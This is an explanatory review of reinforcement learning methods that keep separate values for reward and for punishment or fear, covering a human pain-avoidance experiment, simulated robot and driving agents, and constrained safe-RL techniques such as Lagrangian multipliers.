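A reviewer argued that the combination isn't strictly safe, because a large enough reward would still lead the agent to its death. Under the scoring rule, an agent that weights reward and fear equally favours a dangerous action if its Q-value exceeds that of withdrawing by more than the fear value. With a weight of 0.9 on fear, the difference has to be more than nine times the fear value. A large enough reward can outweigh fear unless the weight is 1, in which case the agent ignores rewards entirely. The researchers replied that the fear memory protects the agent "up to a point".

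### Would a larger penalty do the same?

The same reviewer thought that ordinary Q-learning with a larger punishment would probably reproduce the simulation results. The study included a plain Q-learner but not one with larger punishments. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues accepted that an instrumental system alone might behave similarly and said they do not argue that the fear system is necessary.

Some algebra supports the reviewer. Suppose the agent stored fear as a punishment value for each action, Q-, and learned it for the same future behaviour as Q. Then Q = Q+ + Q-, and the score becomes:

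(1 − ω)(Q+ + Q-) + ω Q- = (1 − ω) Q+ + Q-

The agent would rank actions like a single-value learner with penalties 1/(1 − ω) times as large, or twice as large when ω is 0.5 and ten times as large when it is 0.9. The actual model adds fear only to withdrawal actions, and it learns F from the agent's own behaviour but Q as if the agent will take the best next action. Even so, a larger penalty could plausibly produce much of the benefit of a fixed fear weight.

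A flexible weight is harder to imitate because it can make the agent more cautious everywhere at once, without any relearning, as the mood-like mechanism did in the earlier grid worlds. This requires only a punishment value in addition to the combined one.

The researchers also defend the fear system by suggesting that fear may be how the brain makes punishment count for more. The neural basis of fear, including the amygdala, is well known, whereas brain scans have not reliably located a region that scales punishments up or down. This is a reason to include a fear system in a model of people, but not in a robot.

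### Jellyfish that give shocks

To look for a flexible fear weight in people, the researchers recruited 30 adults and analysed data from 28 of them. The participants wore a virtual reality headset and met 240 jellyfish, one at a time. Each jellyfish turned one of four colours, and the participant had to touch it or pull their hand back within about two seconds. They then received a painful electric shock to the hand or nothing. The shock was set at 80% of the highest level the person was willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

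The table shows the chance of a shock after touching and after withdrawing.

| Jellyfish | First 120 trials: touch / withdraw | Last 120 trials: touch / withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% |
| 2 | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| 3 | 50% / 50% | 20% / 80% |
| 4 | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |

A person who always made the best choice would receive 66 shocks on average, and one who chose at random would receive 120. Participants averaged 89, so they learned but were far from perfect.

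If fear makes people withdraw, they should pull back too often from jellyfish they ought to touch. They should also withdraw quickly and touch slowly. If the influence of fear depends on surprise, these effects should weaken in the second half, when jellyfish 3 and 4 became more predictable and the other two stayed the same.

Direct measures did not clearly show any of this. The withdrawal bias narrowly missed statistical significance in choices (p = 0.0504) and also missed it in reaction times (p = 0.09). Neither bias fell significantly (p = 0.76 and p = 0.15). Overall, people touched the jellyfish more often than they withdrew. The researchers argue that these measures were too noisy, partly because they can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random try.

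The evidence for flexible fear therefore comes from fitting four models to the data. The simplest only learned from shocks. The second added a constant preference for touching or withdrawing, the third also added a fixed fear weight, and the last made that weight depend on surprise. The scores below estimate how well each model would predict new data, and lower is better.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
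|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a constant preference | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With a fixed fear weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With a surprise-based fear weight | 7,864 | 12,206 |

Adding a constant preference improved the fit most. Adding a fixed fear weight helped little, and letting that weight change with surprise helped more. The improvement for any one choice was tiny. Across 6,720 choices, the scores correspond to an average probability of about 55.4% for the choice a person made with the fixed weight and about 55.7% with the changing weight, compared with 50% for guessing.

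To account for reaction times, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one action or the other. The difference between the two actions' scores set how fast the evidence built up. The flexible model reproduced reaction times well for withdrawing but less well for touching.

### Other reasons the flexible model could fit better

Lowering the fear weight from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the influence of fear, but it also doubles the weight on Q from 0.4 to 0.8, so the model's choices depend more on what it has learned and less on chance. People might simply have become more consistent with practice, which the other three models could represent only through learning itself, because each kept the randomness of choice constant. A model without fear whose choices became less random over time would test this explanation, but the researchers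 did not include one.

The design makes the problem worse, because uncertainty only ever decreased. Anything else that changed over the 240 trials, such as practice, fatigue or getting used to the shocks, could look like an effect of surprise. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable.

Surprise is also different from lack of control. For someone who has learned the odds, the average prediction error is 0.5 when the chance of a shock is 50% and 0.32 when it is 20%. But if a jellyfish gave a shock every time, whatever the person did, the error would fall to zero and the model would turn fear off, even though the person had no control. The researchers note that their measure can't separate different kinds of uncertainty, and they cite work suggesting that control affects the influence of Pavlovian responses more than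 predictability does.

The team recorded brain activity, muscle activity and sweating, but movement made the data too noisy to analyse reliably, so these measurements could not settle whether the withdrawals reflected fear. The sceptical reviewer also called the task artificial because it included a condition in which pulling away from a jellyfish caused a sting, which does not happen in real life. The researchers said they included that condition to balance the design. The journal's editors, however, rated the evidence "convincing".

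The main limitation for the question of separate values is that the jellyfish task had no rewards. Feedback was either -1 or 0, so the instrumental value contained only punishment, and both learners trained on the same shocks. The experiment could test whether fear has its own influence on action, but not whether people store harm separately from a value that combines harm and reward.

A later study from the same group, *Phasic and tonic pain serve distinct functions during adaptive behaviour* (Tong, Denison and colleagues, 2025), did offer both. In it, 25 people collected pineapples in a virtual forest for points worth up to £10. Yellow pineapples were safe, but green ones shocked the hand that picked them up. As the shocks became more painful, people picked fewer green pineapples and went farther to reach yellow ones.

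Tong and colleagues described these choices with a single sum in which reward was positive and pain and the effort of moving were negative. They did not compare it with a model that had a separate fear system, so the result isn't evidence against one. But it shows that people's willingness to give up time and effort to avoid pain is not in itself evidence for a second value.

### Anxiety and chronic pain

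Mahajan, Tong and colleagues connect their model to anxiety and chronic pain, which researchers have explained as the result of too much Pavlovian learning about punishment. An anxious person avoids places that feel threatening. A person with chronic pain may avoid moving and so never find out that movement would bring relief, much as the fearful agent in the T-maze failed to learn about the larger reward.

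Under this model, the problem may instead be a failure to reduce fear once a situation becomes predictable. Two people could be equally afraid in a new place, but only one would still be afraid after many safe visits. The researchers built a grid world for chronic pain in which the agent could also choose to stay still. With a constant fear weight, the agent often stayed stuck in a painful state and failed to reach the goal within 100 steps. With a flexible weight, it overcame its fear and reached the goal efficiently. The researchers compare the stuck agent to rats in an experiment where a quarter of the animals failed to learn to avoid a shock because they froze.

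*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review from the same group, describes another possible cause of persistent pain. People who protect an injured part of the body may miss evidence that it has healed, and so continue to believe that it is injured. This mistaken belief could arise even if the weight on fear were normal. Both accounts predict that avoidance prevents learning, so observing avoidance in patients would not show which one is correct.

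The flexible-fear account makes a distinctive prediction about treatment. If patients have trouble adjusting their fear, training them to tell controllable threats from uncontrollable ones should help more than training them to be less fearful in general. The researchers note that some forms of cognitive behavioural therapy already do something similar, but they have not tested the prediction on patients. The jellyfish experiment studied only healthy people, and the team excluded the one volunteer who turned out to have fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition.

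## Neural networks and simulated robots

A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it needs a neural network rather than a table to estimate values. Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe adapted MaxPain for neural networks as Deep MaxPain in 2018 and 2021. Wang and Uchibe then developed two successors, softDMP in 2024 and klDMP in 2026. Their usual test is a maze in which a small wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting the walls.

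### Deep MaxPain

Deep MaxPain trains one network to estimate Q+ with a max backup and another to estimate Q- with a min backup. The original MaxPain combined the two values, but Deep MaxPain turns each value into a policy and mixes the policies. Its reward-seeking policy makes an action more likely the higher its Q+:

probability of action a ∝ exp(η Q+(s, a))

The number η sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions. Deep MaxPain "flips" the pain-seeking policy that goes with Q-, so that the most harmful actions become the least likely. The robot follows the reward-seeking policy with probability w and the flipped policy with probability 1 − w.

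The mixing weight w can be fixed or change from state to state. In the "hard-max" version, the robot compares the sizes of its reward and punishment values for the current state, and the policy with the larger value takes full control.

Suppose the goal brings +5 and each collision brings -0.5, with discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment. If collisions don't end the episode, the worst thing a robot beside a wall can do is hit it at every step forever, which is worth -0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = -5. The punishment value is -4.5 one move farther from the wall and -4.05 two moves farther. If the goal is 20 moves away, the reward value is about 4.1. The flipped policy therefore steers the robot until it is two moves farther out, and then the reward-seeking policy takes over.

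Before the robot has found the goal, its reward value is close to zero, so the flipped policy takes control as soon as the robot has learned that collisions are punished. This would reduce collisions early in training, when a single-value learner still bumps into walls.

*Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Ananth, 2024) credits the MaxPain approach with faster learning in mazes and better obstacle avoidance in real robots. It criticises the 2021 version of Deep MaxPain for using a fixed setting, called a temperature, to determine how much pain matters at each moment, whereas people weigh pain differently depending on their recent experiences. Ananth proposes setting the weight with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of past inputs. The paper is a research proposal and reports no results.

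### Why flip a pain-seeking policy?

*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, the 2024 paper that introduced softDMP, compares two ways of avoiding pain. One is to learn how to get hurt and then do the opposite, and the other is to learn directly how to avoid pain. The agent could move or stay still in a U-shaped maze of 9 by 9 squares. It received -0.1 for hitting a wall and no feedback for anything else, including reaching the goal.

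With a max backup, every square had a value of 0, because the agent could always avoid the next collision. With a min backup and a discount factor of 0.9, squares along the walls had a value of -1, the next squares -0.9 and the safest squares -0.81. Both methods yield a policy that avoids collisions. The max backup signals danger only when the next move would hit a wall, whereas the flipped policy moves the agent away from walls in advance.

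When the agent had to learn from experience, the max version wandered almost at random throughout training. The flipped version quickly reached the goal at first, then found two safe squares and stayed there for long periods. It received less punishment, but this was a single run. Hiding is also a good strategy only when there is nothing to gain elsewhere. The experiment explains why the flipped policy stays away from danger, but it doesn't show whether a robot with work to do should stay that far away.

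### Softening the max and min

SoftDMP replaces the max and min with an operator that can lie anywhere between them:

soft value = (1/η) log [average of exp(η Q(s′, a′)) over the actions a′]

The table shows the result when the robot has two next actions, with values of 0 and -1.

| η | Soft value | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 0 | Max |
| 10 | -0.07 | |
| 1 | -0.38 | |
| 0 | -0.50 | Average |
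| -1 | -0.62 | |
| -10 | -0.93 | |
| -∞ | -1 | Min |

SoftDMP uses a positive η for Q+ and a negative η for Q-. In a row of 21 squares with a punishment at each end, values fell more steeply towards the ends as η approached -∞. A small positive η also lowered values near the ends, so even a learner with a single set of values can reflect nearby punishment to some extent if it uses a soft maximum instead of a hard one.

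The researchers then tested softDMP on a simulated TurtleBot3 robot in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The robot had a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and could choose among five movements. The reward was +5 for reaching the goal and -0.5 for hitting a wall. Each method had five runs in each of three mazes, one U-shaped, one T-shaped and one made up of three rooms.

The two single-value baselines were DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep neural network, and soft Q-learning, which applies the softened operator to a single value. SoftDMP generally took shorter paths and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain, and soft Q-learning improved on DQN in the same way.

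Soft Q-learning worked best at η = 0, where it values each state as if the robot will act at random from then on. Laroche and colleagues criticised this assumption, but with it the robot avoided collisions very well in the T-maze and the three rooms, without a separate punishment value. Much of the safety may therefore come from making the backup less optimistic, which a single-value learner can also do.

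It is also hard to explain why softDMP beat Deep MaxPain, because the softening was so slight. In the U-maze and the three rooms, the best η for softDMP with separate stores of experience was 1,000 for reward and -1,000 for punishment. With five actions, the softened value then differs from the max or min by at most log(5)/1,000, or about 0.0016, which is tiny compared with the goal's reward of 5. The separate stores, or variation between runs, may account for much of the improvement.

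Another problem with the comparison is that the single-value learners, DQN and soft Q-learning, used a discount factor of 0.9, while the split-value learners used 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment. From 40 moves away, the goal is worth about 0.08 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 3.4 with 0.99. A fairer test would also have tried the single-value learners with a higher discount factor. According to the 2024 paper, the ranking of the methods was sensitive to such settings.

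### Separate stores of experience

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually keep past experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If an agent with separate reward and punishment networks avoids punishment, its buffer fills with safe experiences. The punishment network then has few examples of punishment to learn from, and fewer as the agent gets better at avoiding it.

SoftDMP sorts each experience into one of two buffers, one for training Q+ and the other for training Q-. The probability that an experience goes to the punishment buffer depends on how likely each policy was to take the action:

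D = pain-seeking probability / (pain-seeking probability + reward-seeking probability)

If the pain-seeking policy would take an action 80% of the time and the reward-seeking policy 5% of the time, D is 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94%. If both would take it 10% of the time, D is 50%.

This rule sorts experiences by what the agent already expects, so an unexpected collision can end up in the reward buffer, where the punishment network does not learn from it. Sorting by whether the agent was hurt would avoid this. A single-value learner could also sort this way, for example by drawing half its training samples from collisions.

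In the 2024 robot tests, separate buffers usually worked better than a single one. In the three rooms, however, they shortened the robot's paths and increased its collisions. The researchers suggest that the robot collected fewer useful painful experiences once it began to focus on the goal, so the punishment network may have overfitted to the ones it had.

### Policies that constrain each other

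In Deep MaxPain and softDMP, the robot learns its reward and punishment values almost independently, and the two interact only when it chooses an action. This can make both values unrealistic. The reward value may count a reward that the robot could get only by taking a dangerous route, and the punishment value may count a fall that no robot heading for the goal would risk.

Wang and Uchibe address this in klDMP by making each policy the starting point, or prior, for the other. Each side learns a policy π for its own kind of feedback r but pays a penalty for departing from a companion policy πc:

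J(π) = expected sum of γ^t [r(t) − (1/η) KL(π, πc)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The reward side maximises J, with r+ as feedback and the pain-avoiding policy as its companion. The punishment side minimises J, with r- as feedback and the reward-seeking policy as its companion. Because its η is negative, the punishment side is also penalised for departing from its companion.

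The solution multiplies the companion's probability for each action by a factor that depends on the action's value:

π(a|s) ∝ πc(a|s) exp(η Q(s, a))

Suppose the pain-avoiding policy goes left 80% of the time, and Q+ is 1 for left and 2 for right. With η = 1, the reward-seeking policy goes left about 60% of the time, compared with 27% if it had started from equal probabilities. With η = 10, it goes right more than 99.9% of the time. The two policies are therefore closely linked when η is small and almost independent when it is large.

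The companion policies also enter the backups. If π+ is the reward-seeking policy and πA the pain-avoiding one, the networks learn to match these targets:

target for Q+ = r+ + (γ+/η+) log Σ πA(a′|s′) exp(η+ Q+(s′, a′))

target for Q- = r- + (γ-/η-) log Σ π+(a′|s′) exp(η- Q-(s′, a′))

After each value update, the agent recalculates both policies and uses them in the next update. As a result, it gives less weight to reward that only a reckless robot could reach and to harm that a robot seeking reward would be unlikely to meet.

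This could correct a weakness of the min backup, which treats a one-in-a-million slip from a ledge like a common one. With η- = -1 and a fall worth -10, a 5% chance of slipping passes back a value of about -7, while a one-in-a-million chance passes back only -0.02. The average punishment at a 5% chance is -0.5, so the agent is still very cautious about that risk. Wang and Uchibe compare their update to Expected Sarsa, which averages over the policy's possible next actions, but klDMP takes the probabilities from the companion policy.

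In a first test, Wang and Uchibe trained the two policies separately in a grid world with +1 for the goal and -0.1 for each collision. They then used them as fixed priors in a second round of learning. As η+ decreased, the reward-seeking policy changed gradually from taking shortcuts to staying clear of the walls.

### When a confident policy hides danger

Coupling becomes less stable when both policies are still learning. If the two sides use η and -η, combining the formulas for their policies gives:

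new π+(a|s) ∝ old π+(a|s) exp(η [Q+(s, a) + Q-(s, a)])

The agent computes each new policy from the old one, so any preference compounds with each recalculation. With η = 1,000, if one action's combined value is 0.001 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 after one recalculation and about 22,000 after ten. Early in training, such a small difference may be an error.

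If a reward-seeking policy gives a harmful action zero probability, information about the harm does not spread to earlier states. Suppose the next state has a safe action worth 0 and a collision worth -0.1. The table shows the punishment value that the soft backup passes back, before discounting.

| Prior probability of the collision | Weak coupling (η- = -1,000) | Strong coupling (η- = -10) |
|---|---|---|
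| 50% | -0.099 | -0.062 |
| 15% | -0.098 | -0.023 |
| 1% | -0.095 | -0.002 |
| About 4 × 10^-44 | -0.001 | 0 |

When coupling is weak, the prior has to be extremely confident to hide the collision, but repeated recalculation can make it that confident. A probability of 1% is enough to hide most of the danger when coupling is strong.

Wang and Uchibe's remedy is to blend each prior with a uniform policy that gives every action the same probability:

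softened prior = ε × uniform policy + (1 − ε) × companion policy

At ε = 0 the agent uses the companion policy unchanged, and at ε = 1 it ignores that policy, as softDMP does. With two actions and ε = 0.3, the prior probability of a collision can't fall below 15%, so the collision still affects the backed-up value.

In a grid world with η = 1,000, the agent without this blending took shortcuts and learned little about the danger near walls. With ε = 0.3, punishment values spread farther and the agent visited locations more evenly. Over five runs with different settings, the agent converged quickly on short paths with few collisions when ε was between 0.3 and 0.6. Blending helped most when the coupling was strong, which is consistent with the table.

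Separate buffers also mattered more under strong coupling. In a larger three-room grid of 36 by 19 squares, agents with one buffer or none often fell back on risky shortcuts. Separate buffers made learning more stable and gave the punishment values a clearer pattern, while the reward values hardly changed.

### The robot mazes again

Wang and Uchibe tested klDMP in the same three types of Gazebo maze, again with rewards of +5 for the goal and -0.5 for collisions, and five runs per method. They plotted path lengths and collision rates without giving exact figures.

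| Method | Values learned | Path length | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One | Longest | Most, especially in the three rooms |
| Soft Q-learning | One | Long | Far fewer than DQN |
| SoftDMP | Two | Short | Fell quickly at first, but varied more in the three rooms |
| klDMP | Two, with coupled policies | Competitive | More stable than softDMP |

klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first, so its advantage over softDMP was consistency, not speed. This matters for a real robot, because a method that is safe in four runs and dangerous in the fifth is hard to rely on. But five runs are too few to measure consistency well.

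The settings also make it doubtful that coupling caused the improvement. Wang and Uchibe used η = 1,000 and ε = 0.6. If the robot had five actions, as in 2024, each had a prior probability of at least 12%, and the companion policy could change the result of one backup by at most about 0.002. Even if this happened at every step of a long route, the changes would total about 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 5 for the goal. Coupling could affect the choice between actions of nearly equal value, but rarely when one action was clearly better.

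klDMP also has extra network outputs that learn the policies directly, which softDMP lacks. To isolate the effect of coupling, the researchers could run the robot with ε = 1 and keep everything else the same. They made a comparison of this kind in the grid worlds but not in Gazebo.

Tuning also favoured klDMP. Wang and Uchibe searched for its best η and ε in this study but used settings from earlier work for the baselines. They ran softDMP with η = 10,000, which they describe as its best earlier setting, but the 2024 paper gives 1,000, 100 and 1,000 as the best values for softDMP with separate buffers in the three mazes.

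They did not compare klDMP with constrained reinforcement learning, which sets an explicit limit on harm. They describe the aims as different, since constrained methods try to prevent failures and reward-punishment methods learn from them. Someone choosing a controller for a real robot, though, would have to decide between the two. The 2024 and 2026 tests also took place entirely in simulation, where collisions damage no hardware and sensors behave as programmed.

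Most of this work comes from one group of researchers. Outside that group, Okada had already tried separate evaluations of reward and punishment on a real robot, and reports that it found a better path than with traditional reinforcement learning. In 2019, Kobayashi and colleagues applied a reward-punishment method to a robot that moved objects without grasping them. In the 2021 simulations, Kobayashi split the feedback partly because the method calculates its discount factor from quantities that can be positive or negative, and the factor could exceed 1 if their signs differed. Keeping reward and punishment as two positive numbers prevents this. None of these studies is an independent test of klDMP.

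### A driving agent with a fear signal

Driving is a harder test of safe control because other vehicles move and a late reaction can be fatal. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated driver that uses a fear signal to switch between one policy for ordinary traffic and another for emergencies.

To calculate fear, several neural networks predict what will happen over the next few steps if the car takes a proposed action. Each network estimates the risk of a collision and the uncertainty of its own prediction. Fear is a weighted average:

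fear = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The agent recalculates this signal from predictions every time, so the agent can register fear in a situation where it has never been hurt. The fear value in the jellyfish study instead comes from a record of past pain in each state.

The fear signal feeds two running totals named after brain chemicals. "Norepinephrine" rises with fear, and "serotonin" rises with 1 − fear. The agent uses the weighted difference between them to choose a policy. If both totals have the same update settings, their sum settles at a constant, so each can then be calculated from the other. Treating serotonin as a sign of calm conflicts with the theory that it signals punishment.

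When fear is low, the agent uses the long-term policy, which looks for actions with a high reward value and keeps a combined "fear cost" below a limit:

fear cost = φ × learned cost value + (1 − φ) × fear

The learned cost value is the part of Brain-SAD that most resembles Q-. Brain-SAD learns this separate value for harm by temporal-difference learning, using different networks from those that learn the reward value. The cost value has no min backup, because it predicts the costs that follow from Brain-SAD's own policy. Rong and colleagues describe the cost as, for example, the risk an action incurs, so how well it matches Q- depends on exactly what they count as a cost. If their reward also includes a penalty for collisions, harm counts twice.

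When fear is high, the short-term policy proposes an action and a braking rule corrects it. The rule looks for nearby vehicles that are closing in and calculates how hard the car has to brake:

required braking = (closing speed)² / [2 × (distance − minimum distance)]

If a vehicle is 30 metres away, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the minimum distance is 5 metres, the required deceleration is 2 metres per second squared. If the vehicle is 15 metres away, it rises to 5 metres per second squared. The agent uses the largest deceleration required for any vehicle as its limit. This calculation uses ordinary physics and requires no learned value for punishment.

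### Collisions in the driving tests

Rong and colleagues used SUMO, a traffic simulator, to create intersections without traffic lights. In the medium scene, the car had to cross three streams of traffic while another vehicle turned in suddenly. The hardest scene had five streams and two sudden turns. Another test had six intersections in a row. The researchers averaged the results over three rounds of 150 episodes. They describe these as training rounds, so the figures seem to include collisions during learning.

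They compared Brain-SAD with 14 other agents in the first two of these tests and with three in the last. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision for some of these agents. Iso-Dream++ predicts how the traffic will develop, SafeAuto uses a multimodal language model and traffic rules, and FNI-RL is an earlier agent inspired by fear.

| Agent | Medium scene | Hardest scene | Six intersections |
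|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-SAD | 2.4% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| Iso-Dream++ | 2.7% | 5.6% | Not tested |
| SafeAuto | 3.3% | 3.3% | Not tested |
| FNI-RL | 3.3% | 6.5% | 7.8% |

Brain-SAD had the fewest collisions in all three tests, but its lead was sometimes tiny. Over 450 episodes in the hardest scene, its collision rate was 2.9%, or about 13 collisions, compared with 3.3%, or about 15, for SafeAuto. The researchers reproduced the other agents themselves and adapted them to the simulator, so the original developers might have got better results with them.

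FNI-RL trains a driver against an adversary. The driver seeks reward while keeping its accumulated fear below a limit, and the adversary tries to maximize the driver's fear. According to Rong and colleagues, the driver's fear depends on the current state, not on what an action will lead to. They attribute Brain-SAD's advantage over FNI-RL partly to this difference, but the two agents differ in many other ways.

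Tests that removed parts of Brain-SAD are more informative. In the medium scene, the long-term policy alone had collisions in 2.7% of episodes, almost the same as the full system. Removing the fear cost from that policy raised this to 6.4%. This supports keeping some separate measure of harm, but the test removed the learned cost value and the predicted fear together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

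With the short-term policy alone, the car collided in 6.7% of episodes, and removing the policy's limits on steering and braking raised this to 18%. The largest effect in these tests therefore came from those limits rather than from what the car had learned about punishment.

Despite its fear signal, Brain-SAD drove in a style that Rong and colleagues call "somewhat aggressive" but acceptable. In the hardest scene it finished fastest, in 28.1 seconds on average, but its median time to collision was only 1.1 seconds, compared with nearly 1.6 for Iso-Dream++. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit a nearby vehicle if both kept their current speeds. On a real road, where sensors fail and other drivers behave in ways the simulator doesn't include, a smaller margin could lead to more collisions.

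## Safe learning methods that keep a separate measure of cost

Brain-SAD pursues reward while keeping its fear cost below a limit. The idea of a limit comes from safe reinforcement learning, a branch of engineering where researchers separated harm from reward without drawing on evidence from brains. They did so because a designer often knows how much harm is acceptable, such as one scraped door frame in ten trips, but not how many parcels a scrape is worth.

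### A limit instead of a weight

Most of this work starts from the constrained Markov decision process. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define it by adding a safety cost c, which is never negative, to the usual reward r. The agent has to solve this problem:

maximise the average of r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

while the average of c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … stays at or below d

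The number d is the cost budget. If r contains only rewards and c is the size of each punishment (c = −r-), the agent learns much the same two quantities as a split-value learner. The expected cost of an action is then −Q-, calculated for the agent's own policy without a min backup.

The most common solution is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier λ changes during training:

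λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". It rises while the agent is over its cost budget and falls while the agent is under it.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a fast route, where it earns 10 per trip and scrapes the door frame on one trip in five, or a slow route, where it earns 7 and never scrapes the frame. The designer allows an average of 0.1 scrapes per trip. With a penalty of λ per scrape, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2λ, so the robot prefers it until λ passes 15. With η = 10, each fast trip raises λ by 1 on average and each slow trip lowers it by 1.

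| Price of a scrape | Route | Scrapes per trip | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | Always fast | 0.2 | 10 |
| Fixed at 20 | Always slow | 0 | 7 |
| Learned, once it reaches 15 | Fast and slow in turn | 0.1 | 8.5 |

Suppose a fixed mixing weight of 20 on scrapes prevents all of them, and the designer later doubles the reward for deliveries. The routes now earn 20 and 14, and the robot prefers the fast one unless the weight is above 30, so the fixed weight no longer prevents any scrapes. A learned weight rises until the robot is within the limit again.

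The learned multiplier offers little protection at the start, however. If it starts at 0, the robot makes 16 fast trips before it first tries the slow route, and on those trips it scrapes the frame at twice the permitted rate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that an agent may break the limit while learning if its multiplier is too small, and may learn too slowly if the multiplier starts too large.

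### Finding the right price

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should use limits for non-negotiable requirements. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the classifier within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 did. The classifier with the learned multiplier was 84% accurate at the limit, compared with 74% for the one whose fixed penalty came closest.

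They concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works. The test also involved no reinforcement learning, so it is stronger evidence about ease of tuning than about safe behaviour.

Some problems have no correct fixed penalty. In another of the group's examples, a program chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best choice is about 0.52. With any fixed penalty below 1, the program chooses π/2 and exceeds the limit, and with any penalty above 1 it chooses 0, which makes cos x larger than necessary. An ordinary learned multiplier doesn't settle on the right answer either, but one with damping, which reduces its swings, did so at every limit the group tried.

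*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed multiplier on cost transfers poorly between tasks. A multiplier that barely affects an agent in one task could stop an agent from doing another. The paper looks for the largest multiplier that leaves an agent with more than 75% of the return it would earn if cost didn't count. Among the values tested, this was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 in two other environments and 30 in another two.

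Learning the size of the penalty doesn't remove every difficulty. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that had to remove patterns from a grid without disturbing others. Below a penalty of about 0.35, the exact size made little difference. Above that, the agents first got worse at the task and only then became safer, so no penalty size gave both good performance and few side effects. A learned multiplier would have passed through the same range of penalties, and could have found a good compromise only if the agents were able to learn behavior that achieved it.

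Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits provide more accountability than penalties, because anyone who relaxes a limit has to change a stated number, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a system that stays within its limit in training may still exceed it in use.

### Unstable prices and bad episodes

In the example with two routes, the robot keeps switching because the multiplier on cost keeps crossing 15. Real agents do something similar on a larger scale. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the usual multiplier responds to the sum of past violations, so it lags behind the agent's behaviour and then overshoots. They added two terms, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast the cost is changing, much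 as an engineer would steady a thermostat.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that many existing methods still oscillate and keep returning to behaviour with high reward and high risk. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances.

Even a stable multiplier controls only the average cost, so some episodes can still have very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods on a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal. The table shows costs during training. TRPO is a standard method for training a policy, and the PID version uses the multiplier that Stooke and colleagues proposed.

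| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 19.9 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The PID multiplier cut the average cost by about 30%, but its worst episodes were worse than those of the agent with no safety method. Sauté almost eliminated the cost while losing only 5% of the reward. It adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state and builds the limit into the reward, so an agent with one value can learn to stay within the limit. Like the simulated arm's artificial sense of pain, this extra input can make learning safer without a second value.

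The Lagrangian method does better in other comparisons, but they don't show that it prevents unsafe actions during learning. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), it was the safest of three families of methods overall, although it had trouble learning the task with robot arms. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), an agent had to reach a goal among hazards. The paper's proposed method never took an unsafe action, while two Lagrangian agents and a third constrained method all did as they learned.

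### Why a large penalty can wear off

A designer who can't find the right penalty for a disaster may not be able to solve the problem by making the penalty enormous. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows why for a deep Q-network (DQN). Once the agent learns to avoid a disaster, the last examples of it eventually drop out of the replay buffer, and the network stops training on them. However large the penalty was, the network's estimates for states near the danger can then drift until the agent tries those states again.

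In one test game, a player walks along a hill. Higher positions bring more reward, but the player dies by going over the top, so the best strategy is to climb to a certain height and then turn back. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to survive, but with further training it began to walk uphill every time and so kept dying.

Their solution was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever the agent died, the program stored the last few states before the death in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The fear model trained on equal numbers from each, so it kept seeing dangerous states however rarely the agent visited them. The agent then learned from this target, where F is the predicted probability of catastrophe:

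target for Q = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

Here λ is a fixed fear factor, not a learned weight. The penalty lasts because the program recalculates it from the fear model at every update.

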